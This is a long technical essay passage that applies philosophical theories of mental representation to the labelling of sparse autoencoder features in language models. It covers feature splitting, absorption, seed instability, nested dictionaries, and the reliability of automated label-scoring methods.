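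Ruth Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. In the frog's case, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that moves the tongue. The consumer's function is to feed the frog. It fed past frogs, and so helped them survive, only when there was food where the tongue went. The state therefore represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food.

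Karen Neander gave more weight to the system that produces the state. The frog's visual system evolved to respond to size, darkness and movement, and cannot detect nutrients. In her view, the state therefore represents a small, dark, moving thing. If a small, dark, moving pellet triggers the state, the frog's vision has made no mistake, even though the pellet is not food.

Paul Pietroski challenges Millikan's theory with imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red, but on Millikan's theory it represents the absence of snorf, since their absence made the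 climb useful.

Even when a state's function is agreed, several descriptions of its content may remain. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga discusses neurons that guide dragonflies to their prey in 95% of attempts. One question is whether the neurons represent the mosquito or something later in the causal chain, such as the pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye. Artiga thinks Millikan's theory can settle this in favour of the mosquito, because patterns of light do not feed a dragonfly. The other question is which property of the mosquito the neurons represent. Being a mosquito, being nutritious and being small enough to catch all help to explain why the neurons were useful, and Artiga argues that Millikan's theory does not determine which of these is the content. The same question would arise for a coffee feature, which could represent "coffee", "drinks with caffeine" or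 "things people order in cafés".

On a teleosemantic theory, researchers might confirm a label by comparing saved copies of the model from different stages of training to find out which predictions improved as the feature developed. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that developers train language models in several stages with different objectives, so it is unclear which stage gives a state its function. The labeler's wishes are not part of the training history, so if training favoured a feature because it tracked fiction, an auditor who labels it "lies" is mistaken. The labeler's purposes can legitimately affect the label only where the training history leaves several descriptions open.

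### How later processes use a state

Nicholas Shea's theory also relies on function but focuses more on what happens inside the system. A component represents a property if it carries information about that property and this information helps explain how the system reliably performs a task that evolution or learning shaped it to perform.

Because Shea's theory allows states to acquire content through learning, it can handle Donald Davidson's Swampman, a thought experiment that troubles older teleosemantic theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact physical copy of a person. The copy, Swampman, has no evolutionary history, so on the older theories his states are about nothing. Shea accepts this for the first moments, but holds that Swampman's states acquire content as he acts and learns from the results. Landau and Keren (2026) apply the case to AI in *The Concept of Representation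 in ML*. Language models did not evolve either, but they could acquire content in the same way during training.

Yetman uses a map of Toronto to illustrate how representation depends on use. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A visitor choosing a route uses the information about the streets and not the information about the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. If the visitor used the map only to soak up spilled milk, they would not be using its information about the streets.

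Unlike Shea, Yetman does not tie representation to successful behaviour. Someone who reads the compass rose on a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, but they still have a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore requires that a representation enable behaviour that is robust to small changes in circumstances, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. This difference would matter for a model trained to give wrong answers, which might do so reliably by representing the right answers and avoiding them.

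On this kind of theory, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effects to confirm the label "coffee". If later layers use the feature as information about coffee, suppressing it should make "mug" and "espresso" less likely in a passage about breakfast. If they use it as information about spelling, suppressing it should affect how the model completes a word that begins with "coff". Once researchers have chosen which of the model's tasks to study, the effect of a given intervention on those tasks is not up to them.

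### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan denies that there is a further fact about what a state really represents. In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that cognitive scientists explain a capacity by describing the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the steps it uses to compute it, and the facts about the environment that make the computation useful. An early stage of vision, for instance, takes the light intensity at each point of an image and computes the rate at which the intensity changes. In ordinary scenes, this helps an animal find the edges of objects.

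That explanation is complete without any claim about what the output represents. Scientists who add that it "represents an edge" are giving what Egan calls a gloss, an informal description that serves some purpose. One purpose is to distinguish the mechanism's accurate responses, caused by edges, from its mistakes, caused by something else. Egan applied this to the frog in a reply to a reader. A scientist may read the frog's state as "fly" to explain its place in its environment, as "food" to explain its survival, or as "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism catches prey.

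Egan's account suits neural networks because anyone who has a model's weights can compute exactly what it does. "Coffee" and "the letters 'coff'" would be two glosses on one direction. The evidence for each would be the feature's correlations in ordinary text and its part in the computation, and a gloss such as "tax law" would fail because neither supports it. But two labelers who agreed about all the correlations and the whole computation would have nothing left to disagree about. For Egan, a purpose is an ordinary part of attributing content. A critic who accuses a labeler of crediting the model with a concept it lacks would have to show that the label misleads people about the correlations or the computation.

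The reader objected that Egan cannot confine purposes to the gloss. Someone who calls part of a frog a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted it, since a chemist could describe the same processes without mentioning prey. Egan replied that scientists use content to describe the capacity they want to explain, but need not use it in the explanation itself. Similarly, researchers might set out to explain how a model lies and do so in terms of only weights and activations.

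Other critics question Egan's view that vehicles are real and only their contents depend on purposes. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call this combination "uneasy bedfellows". *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) defends content as a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of neuroscience. Yetman makes a similar case with an example from Shea, in which a squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes. A purely physical account would need a different explanation for each route, but a single explanation covers them all if the squirrel represents the feeder and its location.

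Egan could accept that this explanation is useful and still call it a gloss. The disagreement therefore has little effect on which experiments researchers should do, and mainly affects what they may conclude when two labels are consistent with the same experimental results. Egan would let them keep whichever label suits their question, while a teleosemanticist would usually say that they had not yet found the right one.

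### Mistakes by the model and mistakes in the label

Suppose a model's early layers activate a feature whenever the letters "coff" appear, and its later layers then make words such as "mug" and "espresso" more likely. This improved the model's predictions because nearly every "coff" in the training text belonged to "coffee". The feature also activates when the model processes a sentence about a coffin, and the theories differ on what it represents in that case.

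| Theory | What the feature represents | Verdict on the response to "coffin" |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | The letters, which match its activity best | Correct, so the label "coffee" is wrong |
| Millikan | Coffee, because later layers did well in training when the text was about coffee | A mistake by the model |
| Neander | The letters, because training shaped the early layers to respond to them | Correct, so the label "coffee" is wrong |
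| Shea | Coffee, if information about coffee explains the model's success | A mistake by the model |
| Egan | Either, depending on what we want to explain | A mistake only if we read the feature as "coffee" |

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, describes how researchers could misread such a case. A direction in an image model represents horses but is also active on a picture of a cow at night. Researchers who look only at correlations will probably call the direction polysemantic, when the model has actually misclassified the cow. The speakers suggest asking what training optimised the direction to do. One commenter suggests checking what the model predicts as a result of the activation. If it predicts brown fur half the time and black-and-white patches half the time, then "horse or cow at night" is a fair description of the direction. If it confidently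 predicts a horse, the activation was a mistake.

Allowing for mistakes by the model also lets labelers explain away evidence against their labels. A labeler whose "deception" feature responds to jokes could say that the model mistakes jokes for deception, and no list of activating passages could disprove this. The labeler needs evidence from the model's behaviour to support this claim. If the model handles the jokes well while the feature is active and worse without it, the feature is useful there and the label is too narrow.

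### Tests for neural networks

Harding turns these requirements into tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property of the input while a model performs a task. She proposes that the pattern must carry information about the property, that the model must use that information for the task, and that it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

For the first condition, researchers train a probe and check that it works on new inputs. For the second, they remove the information and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular moves the probabilities to about 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the output instead changes to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were",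 the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

The intervention must also preserve the other information in the activations, which is difficult because the same activations can carry information about many properties. Harding suggests training more probes to check that this information survives. But nobody can do this for every property, and people may have no concept for some of them.

Harding's third test starts with an error by the model. In her invented example, the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations to carry the information "noun" but leaves them otherwise unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the result supports the researcher's suspicion. Likewise, if suppressing the coffee feature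 in the sentence about a coffin improves the model's predictions, the feature's response there was probably a mistake.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out when a model's internal state counts as a belief, has counterparts to the first two conditions but treats the third as redundant for its purposes.

Harding's method still depends partly on the researcher's purposes. The researcher specifies the task and decides which other properties to check. Harding also says that how much evidence we need before calling something a representation depends on our "explanatory interests". Two careful teams could therefore disagree about a borderline feature, but no threshold would justify a label if removing the information had no effect on the task.

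According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes what the concept contributes to the model's predictions. Freiesleben applies these criteria to network dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 to match units in image classifiers with concepts. Bau's team compared the region of an image where a unit was most active with the region that people had marked as, say, an airplane. They counted a unit as a match if the overlap was more than 4% of the two regions' combined area. Even in the best examples they showed, the overlap was only 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane".

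The second criterion gave even weaker results. In a follow-up study, removing individual units reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably have little effect on how well the network recognises airplanes. That does not follow if the units are redundant, since the network might perform well after losing any one of them but not after losing all of them. The results are better evidence against the claim that each unit represents "airplane" than against the claim that the network does. They also concern individual units, not SAE features.

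Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, examines the same method and asks how anyone knows that the concept is "airplane". The network was trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars, not to find airplanes. Network dissection can only assign concepts from a fixed list, and the best match may still be wrong. People can look at the images, but one region of an image fits many descriptions. Where people see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz compares this with W. V. Quine's argument that a linguist who hears an unfamiliar word when a rabbit runs past cannot tell from such occasions alone whether it means "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit".

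Räz concludes that it takes human interpretation to say that the network learned "airplane". This does not by itself make the content depend on the interpreter. A doctor has to interpret an X-ray, but whether the bone is broken does not depend on what the doctor thinks. Räz also suggests that researchers could find better evidence by looking for connections between concepts, combining several methods, and building artificial images that separate the tube from the plane. Connections are relevant because having a concept partly means grasping how it relates to others, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs.

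The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that the internal representations of large models grow more alike because they all approximate one underlying reality. Huh's team measured this likeness by checking whether inputs that one model treats as similar are also similar for another. Landau and Keren object that this kind of agreement does not settle what an internal state represents, because it cannot solve the disjunction problem. Two models could agree perfectly about which passages resemble each other while both responded to "coffee" and "coffin" in the same way, and we still could not tell whether they shared a concept or a mistake. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that chance agreement increases as models grow. When Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared,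 although some more local similarities remained.

Landau and Keren think stronger claims about what models represent would require researchers to identify the states that carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their causal role. Even the first step is uncertain with SAE features, because dictionaries of different widths divide the same activations into different directions.

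## Comparisons of dictionaries of different sizes

Base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of letters and digits, provided an early example of how a feature changes when the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on the same layer of a small language model. The dictionary with 512 features had a single base64 feature, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, which together covered about the same text, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers used the term "feature splitting" for this replacement of one feature by several narrower ones in a wider dictionary.

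One of the three features was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that its strings contained readable text when decoded. Nobody had been looking for that distinction, so it can't have come from the labelers' expectations. The digit feature also raised the probability of a digit as the next token much less than the letter feature did. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit should not follow a single-digit token.

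Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has a definite set of "true features", many of them nearly alike. A narrow dictionary would have to represent each group of similar features with one direction, while a wider one could separate them. On this view, "digits in base64" describes part of what "base64" covers, and both labels can be true. But the dictionaries did not form a neat hierarchy, because some features in a narrow dictionary split and parts of them merged with parts of other features in the next wider one.

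### Why the sparsity penalty favours splitting

Features can also split when the model doesn't represent anything more specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each colour and shape has its own direction of length 1, all six directions are at right angles, and a blue square produces the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. One dictionary has six features, one for each colour and each shape. Another has nine, one for each combination. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, so their training losses differ only in the sparsity penalty.

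| Dictionary | Features active for a blue square | Strength | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | "blue" and "square" | 1 each | 0 | 2λ |
| Nine features | "blue square" | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41λ |

The sum of the two directions has length √2, or about 1.41, which is less than 1 + 1. The nine-feature dictionary therefore has the lower loss for any value of λ. It also does better under designs that limit the number of active features, since it needs only one active feature instead of two. "Blue" has split into three features, although the network stores only colours and shapes. A labeler who looked at the "blue square" feature would see only blue squares, and the label would get a perfect detection score.

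The example assumes that every blue square is equally blue and equally square. If blueness and squareness varied independently, a single direction could not reproduce every mixture, so merging colour with shape would reduce accuracy. The penalty is therefore most likely to merge concepts that occur together in fixed proportions.

### Missing information and composite features

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Their first method, stitching, adds features from a wider dictionary to a narrower one and measures how well the result reconstructs the model's activations. A feature that lowers the error carries information the narrower dictionary lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates information it already covered.

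Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a shortcut. This is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as new if its cosine with every feature in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7, because adding such features tended to lower the error. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 features (about 43%) in the second-narrowest dictionary were new compared with the narrowest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the narrower dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wider dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

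This is good evidence that narrow dictionaries leave things out, because it relies on the model's activations and not on anyone's labels. An auditor who finds no feature for a concept in a narrow dictionary should not conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept.

The other features overlapped with the narrow dictionary. Some were simple splits, but others resembled several of its features at once, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To decompose such features, the researchers trained a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 parts and used about four of them, on average, to reconstruct each direction. It decomposed the "Albert Einstein" feature into parts with labels such as "famous people", "science and scientists", "German" and "words starting with a capital E". The parts of a feature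 for the Android operating system included ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The parts accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions. When a language model read the labels of a feature's parts and had to pick the feature's own label from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a dictionary of similar width trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

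Leask and colleagues conclude that features in wide dictionaries are often not atomic, meaning that they divide further. But a direction can divide into parts even if the model uses it as a whole. If GPT-2 stored Einstein as one unit and used that unit to make words about physics and Germany more likely, the Einstein direction would probably still lie close to the directions for physics and Germany. The quiz compares labels only with other labels, so it can't show whether the model uses a direction as a whole.

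They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, and they doubt that any dictionary width produces one. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and they studied only two models and no very wide dictionaries. They advise trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. For instance, 512 features might work better for detecting base64 of any sort, and 4,096 for finding readable messages hidden in it.

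### Exceptions that a label hides

A general feature can also remain in a wider dictionary but fail to respond in some cases where more specific features respond instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this absorption in *A is for Absorption* and studied it using the first letters of words, which are not open to dispute. They asked Google's model Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and checked which SAE features tracked those letters. For comparison, they trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations. On average, every dictionary's features were worse than the probes at identifying first letters.

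One feature seemed clearly to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A feature for the word "short" activated instead. This second feature's direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the first's did, but it was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the letter.

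The researchers then tested whether the model used this information. Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When they first removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the information while the feature that seemed to stand for it was inactive, so Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that information is absent.

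Absorption has the same cause as the split in the colour example. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can put both facts into one feature and leave the "starts with S" feature off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with four invented features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the correct direction for the more general feature but didn't activate it when the specific one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

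The label "starts with S" therefore describes the feature's direction correctly but not its responses. A labeler is unlikely to notice, because the passages that activate the feature all fit the label. A detection test will reveal the error only if its passages happen to include exceptions such as "short". Chanin and colleagues also found separate features for words that start with a capital "L" and words that start with a lowercase "l". This split is easier to handle because people can state the rule and allow for it.

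*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that researchers measure absorption against the directions of their own probes, not against the model's own units. A model may itself merge features that tend to occur together, so a dictionary that doesn't match the researchers' list could still be describing the model correctly. This objection is much weaker for "short", because the intervention showed that the "starts with S" part of the direction affected how the model spelled the word. A gap in a feature for "female names" or "deception" would need a similar check.

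Nobody's interests explain why "short" is an exception. Any linguist would count it as a word that starts with S, and the model also treats it as one. So a label can misdescribe a model because of how researchers trained the SAE, even if the labeler had no stake in the answer.

### Nested dictionaries

If the loss causes these gaps, a different loss should reduce them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with dictionaries that contain smaller ones, like Russian dolls. In their largest experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations without help, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes up to 65,536. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss adds up the errors at all five sizes:

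loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only. Suppose an early feature for female names stopped responding to "Lily" because a later feature covered that name. The early features would then reconstruct "Lily" badly on their own, and the loss would rise.

The researchers had seen the same gap in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested dictionary with 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a general feature for female words that also activated on "Lily".

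On the first-letter test with Gemma 2 2B, the absorption rate was 0.05 with nested training and 0.49 for a standard dictionary of the same average sparsity. The nested dictionary needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the standard dictionary. But it explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training does not remove all the problems. *C²R* (2026) reports less absorption and less overlap between features with another training method.

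Because the model stayed the same and only the SAE's training changed, many of the original gaps and splits must have come from how the original SAE was trained. This doesn't make the nested dictionary the correct one. Bussmann and colleagues designed it on the assumption that concepts run from general to specific, and the first-letter test favours a dictionary with one general feature per letter. Both choices reflect what they wanted from a dictionary, and are reasonable for anyone who wants a label such as "female names" to cover all female names.

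### The same data with a different seed

The features an SAE learns depend on chance as well as on deliberate choices such as width and loss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries to make the average similarity as high as possible, once using the weights that activate each feature and once using its direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

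For the small model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features per dictionary, 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 per dictionary, 30% were shared. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in another dictionary had a vague label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

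Their percentages depend partly on the type and width of the SAE. Dictionaries trained with the older ReLU design were more stable than those trained with TopK, and overlap fell as dictionaries grew wider. The percentages also depend on the criterion for counting two features as the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions but never be active together, or always be active together but have directions at right angles. This is possible even when their dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. A comparison of directions alone could therefore count a "starts with S" feature that responds to "short" as the same as one that does not.

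*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which features recur. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features were rarer, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their rarity.

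Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in GPT-2 were not simply noise. The individual directions changed from run to run but spanned largely the same subspace, much as two surveyors can describe the same flat field with different pairs of axes. The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that some unstable features in real models may have another origin.

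Different SAE training runs can also divide a continuous concept in different but equally valid ways. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for ages, temperatures and days of the week lie along curved shapes. When they moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly. An SAE often covers such a curve with several features, each active on one stretch. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that an SAE must split a concept to reconstruct it accurately if the concept takes up more dimensions than the number of active features the SAE is allowed. The boundary between a "warm" feature and a "hot" one could therefore depend on the training seed, even though the order from cold to hot comes from the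 model.

Stability does not guarantee a correct label either. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, fewer than 1% of features in ReLU dictionaries were unstable, yet Chanin and colleagues found absorption in such dictionaries too. The penalty can create the same gap with every seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds as well as reconstruction error, which would at least warn readers about labels that depend on a single run.

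### From many dictionaries to chosen features

The claim that no single dictionary is correct, which may seem to imply that researchers choose features rather than discover them, is disputed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is an exact sum of a few "atomic" features, which occur in all combinations and with varied strengths. It proves that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features per input, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. The theorem does not apply to the colour example, because the strengths there never vary and no shape has two colours.

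They also prove that, with suitable sparsity, a dictionary too small to hold all the atomic features will recover the most common ones, and that wider dictionaries will add rarer ones. A general feature that disappears through splitting should therefore return in an even wider dictionary. They test this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072, and some general features did disappear and return. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

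These results are compatible with the low overlap in Llama 3 8B. Narrow dictionaries contain mostly common features, and Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features were the ones that recurred in every run. Peng and colleagues' theory may still fail for other models or for part of what a model represents. A temperature curve, for example, may not break down into atomic features.

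Even if there is no single correct dictionary, researchers don't necessarily choose the features. When one random seed produces the Supreme Court feature and another doesn't, the difference doesn't depend on what the researcher wanted. Dependence on the seed means that the activations and the loss don't fully determine the features, but it isn't evidence that human interests determine the rest.

Researchers often choose a dictionary's width to suit a purpose, but that does not make every result equally good. Stitching can show that a narrow dictionary has missed "make sure", whether or not anyone cares about the phrase. Choosing a width is mostly a case of purpose in selection, because it affects which descriptions of the model are available, while the activations determine whether those descriptions are true. Researchers also chose the sparsity penalty, because they wanted features that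 people could understand. The feature "starts with S, except for 'short'" is a side effect of that choice and serves none of their purposes.

Bricken and colleagues offer some evidence that the broad and the narrow features are both real. Their smallest dictionary had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "remainder" more likely to come next. The dictionary with 16,384 features had a narrower feature for "the" in machine learning texts, which made words like "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. If the model treats these contexts differently, both features describe something it does, and a pluralist about categories would accept both.

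But a composite feature would also make different predictions. Suppose the model stored "mathematical prose" and "machine learning" separately and the SAE merged them to reduce the penalty. The merged feature would still make "classifier" more likely, because one of its parts does. To show that the model has the narrower category, researchers would need to find an effect that the two parts combined do not produce. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls for a causal test of whether split features have distinct roles, and reports finding no study that shows they do for the split it discusses.

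Researchers could start with base64 by checking whether the model makes a second digit less likely after any single-digit token or only after one inside a base64 string. If it does so everywhere, "digit" and "base64" together would explain the narrower feature's predictions, and researchers would not need to assume that the model has a separate category for digits in base64.

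## Scoring studies of what counts as a good label

People who agree on which features a dictionary contains can still disagree about whether its labels are good. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers have not agreed on how to test labels and often choose a method without giving a theoretical reason. A label can pass one test and fail another because the tests measure different things, such as how well the label predicts activations or how easily a person can understand it.

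### Expert labels with low scores

In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined labels generated by Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, for the first 50 features in a dictionary of about 16,000 for Gemma 2 2B. They wanted a label to cover most of a feature's activations, allow for weak activations and edge cases, have clear limits, mention any clear effect on the model's output, and fit in one or two short sentences.

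By these criteria, 19 of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was easier to explain by its effect on the output. Two were factually wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that responded to tokens ending in "u". Three were hard to read. One listed days and times in 89 words, although "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough.

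Human experts then wrote labels for 27 features to meet the same criteria. They could read the passages that activated each feature, try their own prompts, and steer the model. An AI agent with similar tools wrote another set. The table gives average scores for the 27 features.

| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
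| AI agent with tools | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts had the best overall score on only one feature. They did much worse on detection and fuzzing, in which a judge model reads and applies the label. They did almost as well on the embedding score, which uses an embedding model to compare the label with each passage.

The sample is small and comes from one layer of one model. The only judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also wrote the automatic labels, so it may have applied labels in its own style more easily. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the expert labels better, but they chose the criteria themselves, and the experts were trying to meet those criteria. Their result is good evidence that the two standards conflict, but weaker evidence that the expert labels are more accurate.

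### Why careful qualifications lose points

One of the features responds to the phrase "so far". Delphi's label was little more than that phrase and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert described the feature as activating on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This fuller label scored 59%.

A hypothetical test shows how little the expert could have gained from the extra detail. Suppose that 50 of 100 passages activate the feature. Of these, 47 contain "so far", two contain "thus far" and one contains "to date", while the other 50 contain none of the three. A judge who makes no mistakes will get 97 passages right with the short label and all 100 with the full one. The extra detail can add at most three points, so the full label will do worse if it leads the judge to make mistakes on one passage in ten. To score 59% with the full label, the judge would have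 to make 41 mistakes. If the expert described the feature correctly, the judge must have lost most of those points by misapplying the label. Parkhamchuk and Payne also think that the qualifications confused the judge, though they did not test this with a stronger judge.

The choice of passages can also prevent a correct qualification from improving a label's score. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but only passages that use "stop" in other ways will reveal the error. If the test picks passages at random from those where the feature is inactive, hardly any will contain "stop", and the broad label will score about as well as the correct one.

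Experts add qualifications partly because they look beyond the top-activating examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that weaker activations, which made up more than 98% of the total, were much noisier and often didn't fit the pattern of the strongest ones. Experts also describe effects on the output, which don't help a judge predict where a feature is active. One expert's label, which said that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications, scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the feature's input scored 85.5%.

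Anyone who uses these scores to improve a labeler will therefore push it towards short descriptions of the input. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised their agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. On one feature, the agent reworded its label 45 times trying to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further. It seldom used steering, because what it learned from steering did not raise its scores. A short label can be true, so this is often a case of purpose in selection. But the label will mislead a reader who takes a description of the input as an account of what the feature does.

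Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves limit the scores, because many have no tidy description. A comparison between features supports this. The best label from any source averaged 91.6% for features whose activation fell mostly on a single token, but only 76.7% for features whose activation was spread over the most tokens. Each group contained only five features. The experts' low scores add little support, since the experts were not trying to score well.

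Detection also doesn't measure how strongly a feature responds. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests this with 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and one that reverses the order of strong and medium activations. Both labels correctly predict which passages activate the feature. A scoring rule that measures strength gave the correct label the higher score 42 percentage points more often than yes-or-no detection did. This difference matters if strong activations have the most effect on the model, as Templeton and colleagues think.

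### Whether a feature keeps its score

A score is of little use if it changes when the feature hasn't. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using the small model Pythia 160M and the larger Apertus 8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score, purity, which measures whether a feature's strong activations occur only on passages that fit its label.

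They changed one part of the process at a time. They drew five random samples of passages, used four text corpora, had two language models write labels, and reworded each label three times without changing its meaning. To measure consistency, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance due to stable differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance among repeated scores for the same feature. If σ²_between is 0.03 and σ²_within is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which the researchers count as good. If σ²_within rises to 0.09, the ICC falls to 0.25, which they count as poor. The estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores show no consistency. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

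| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Labeler | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

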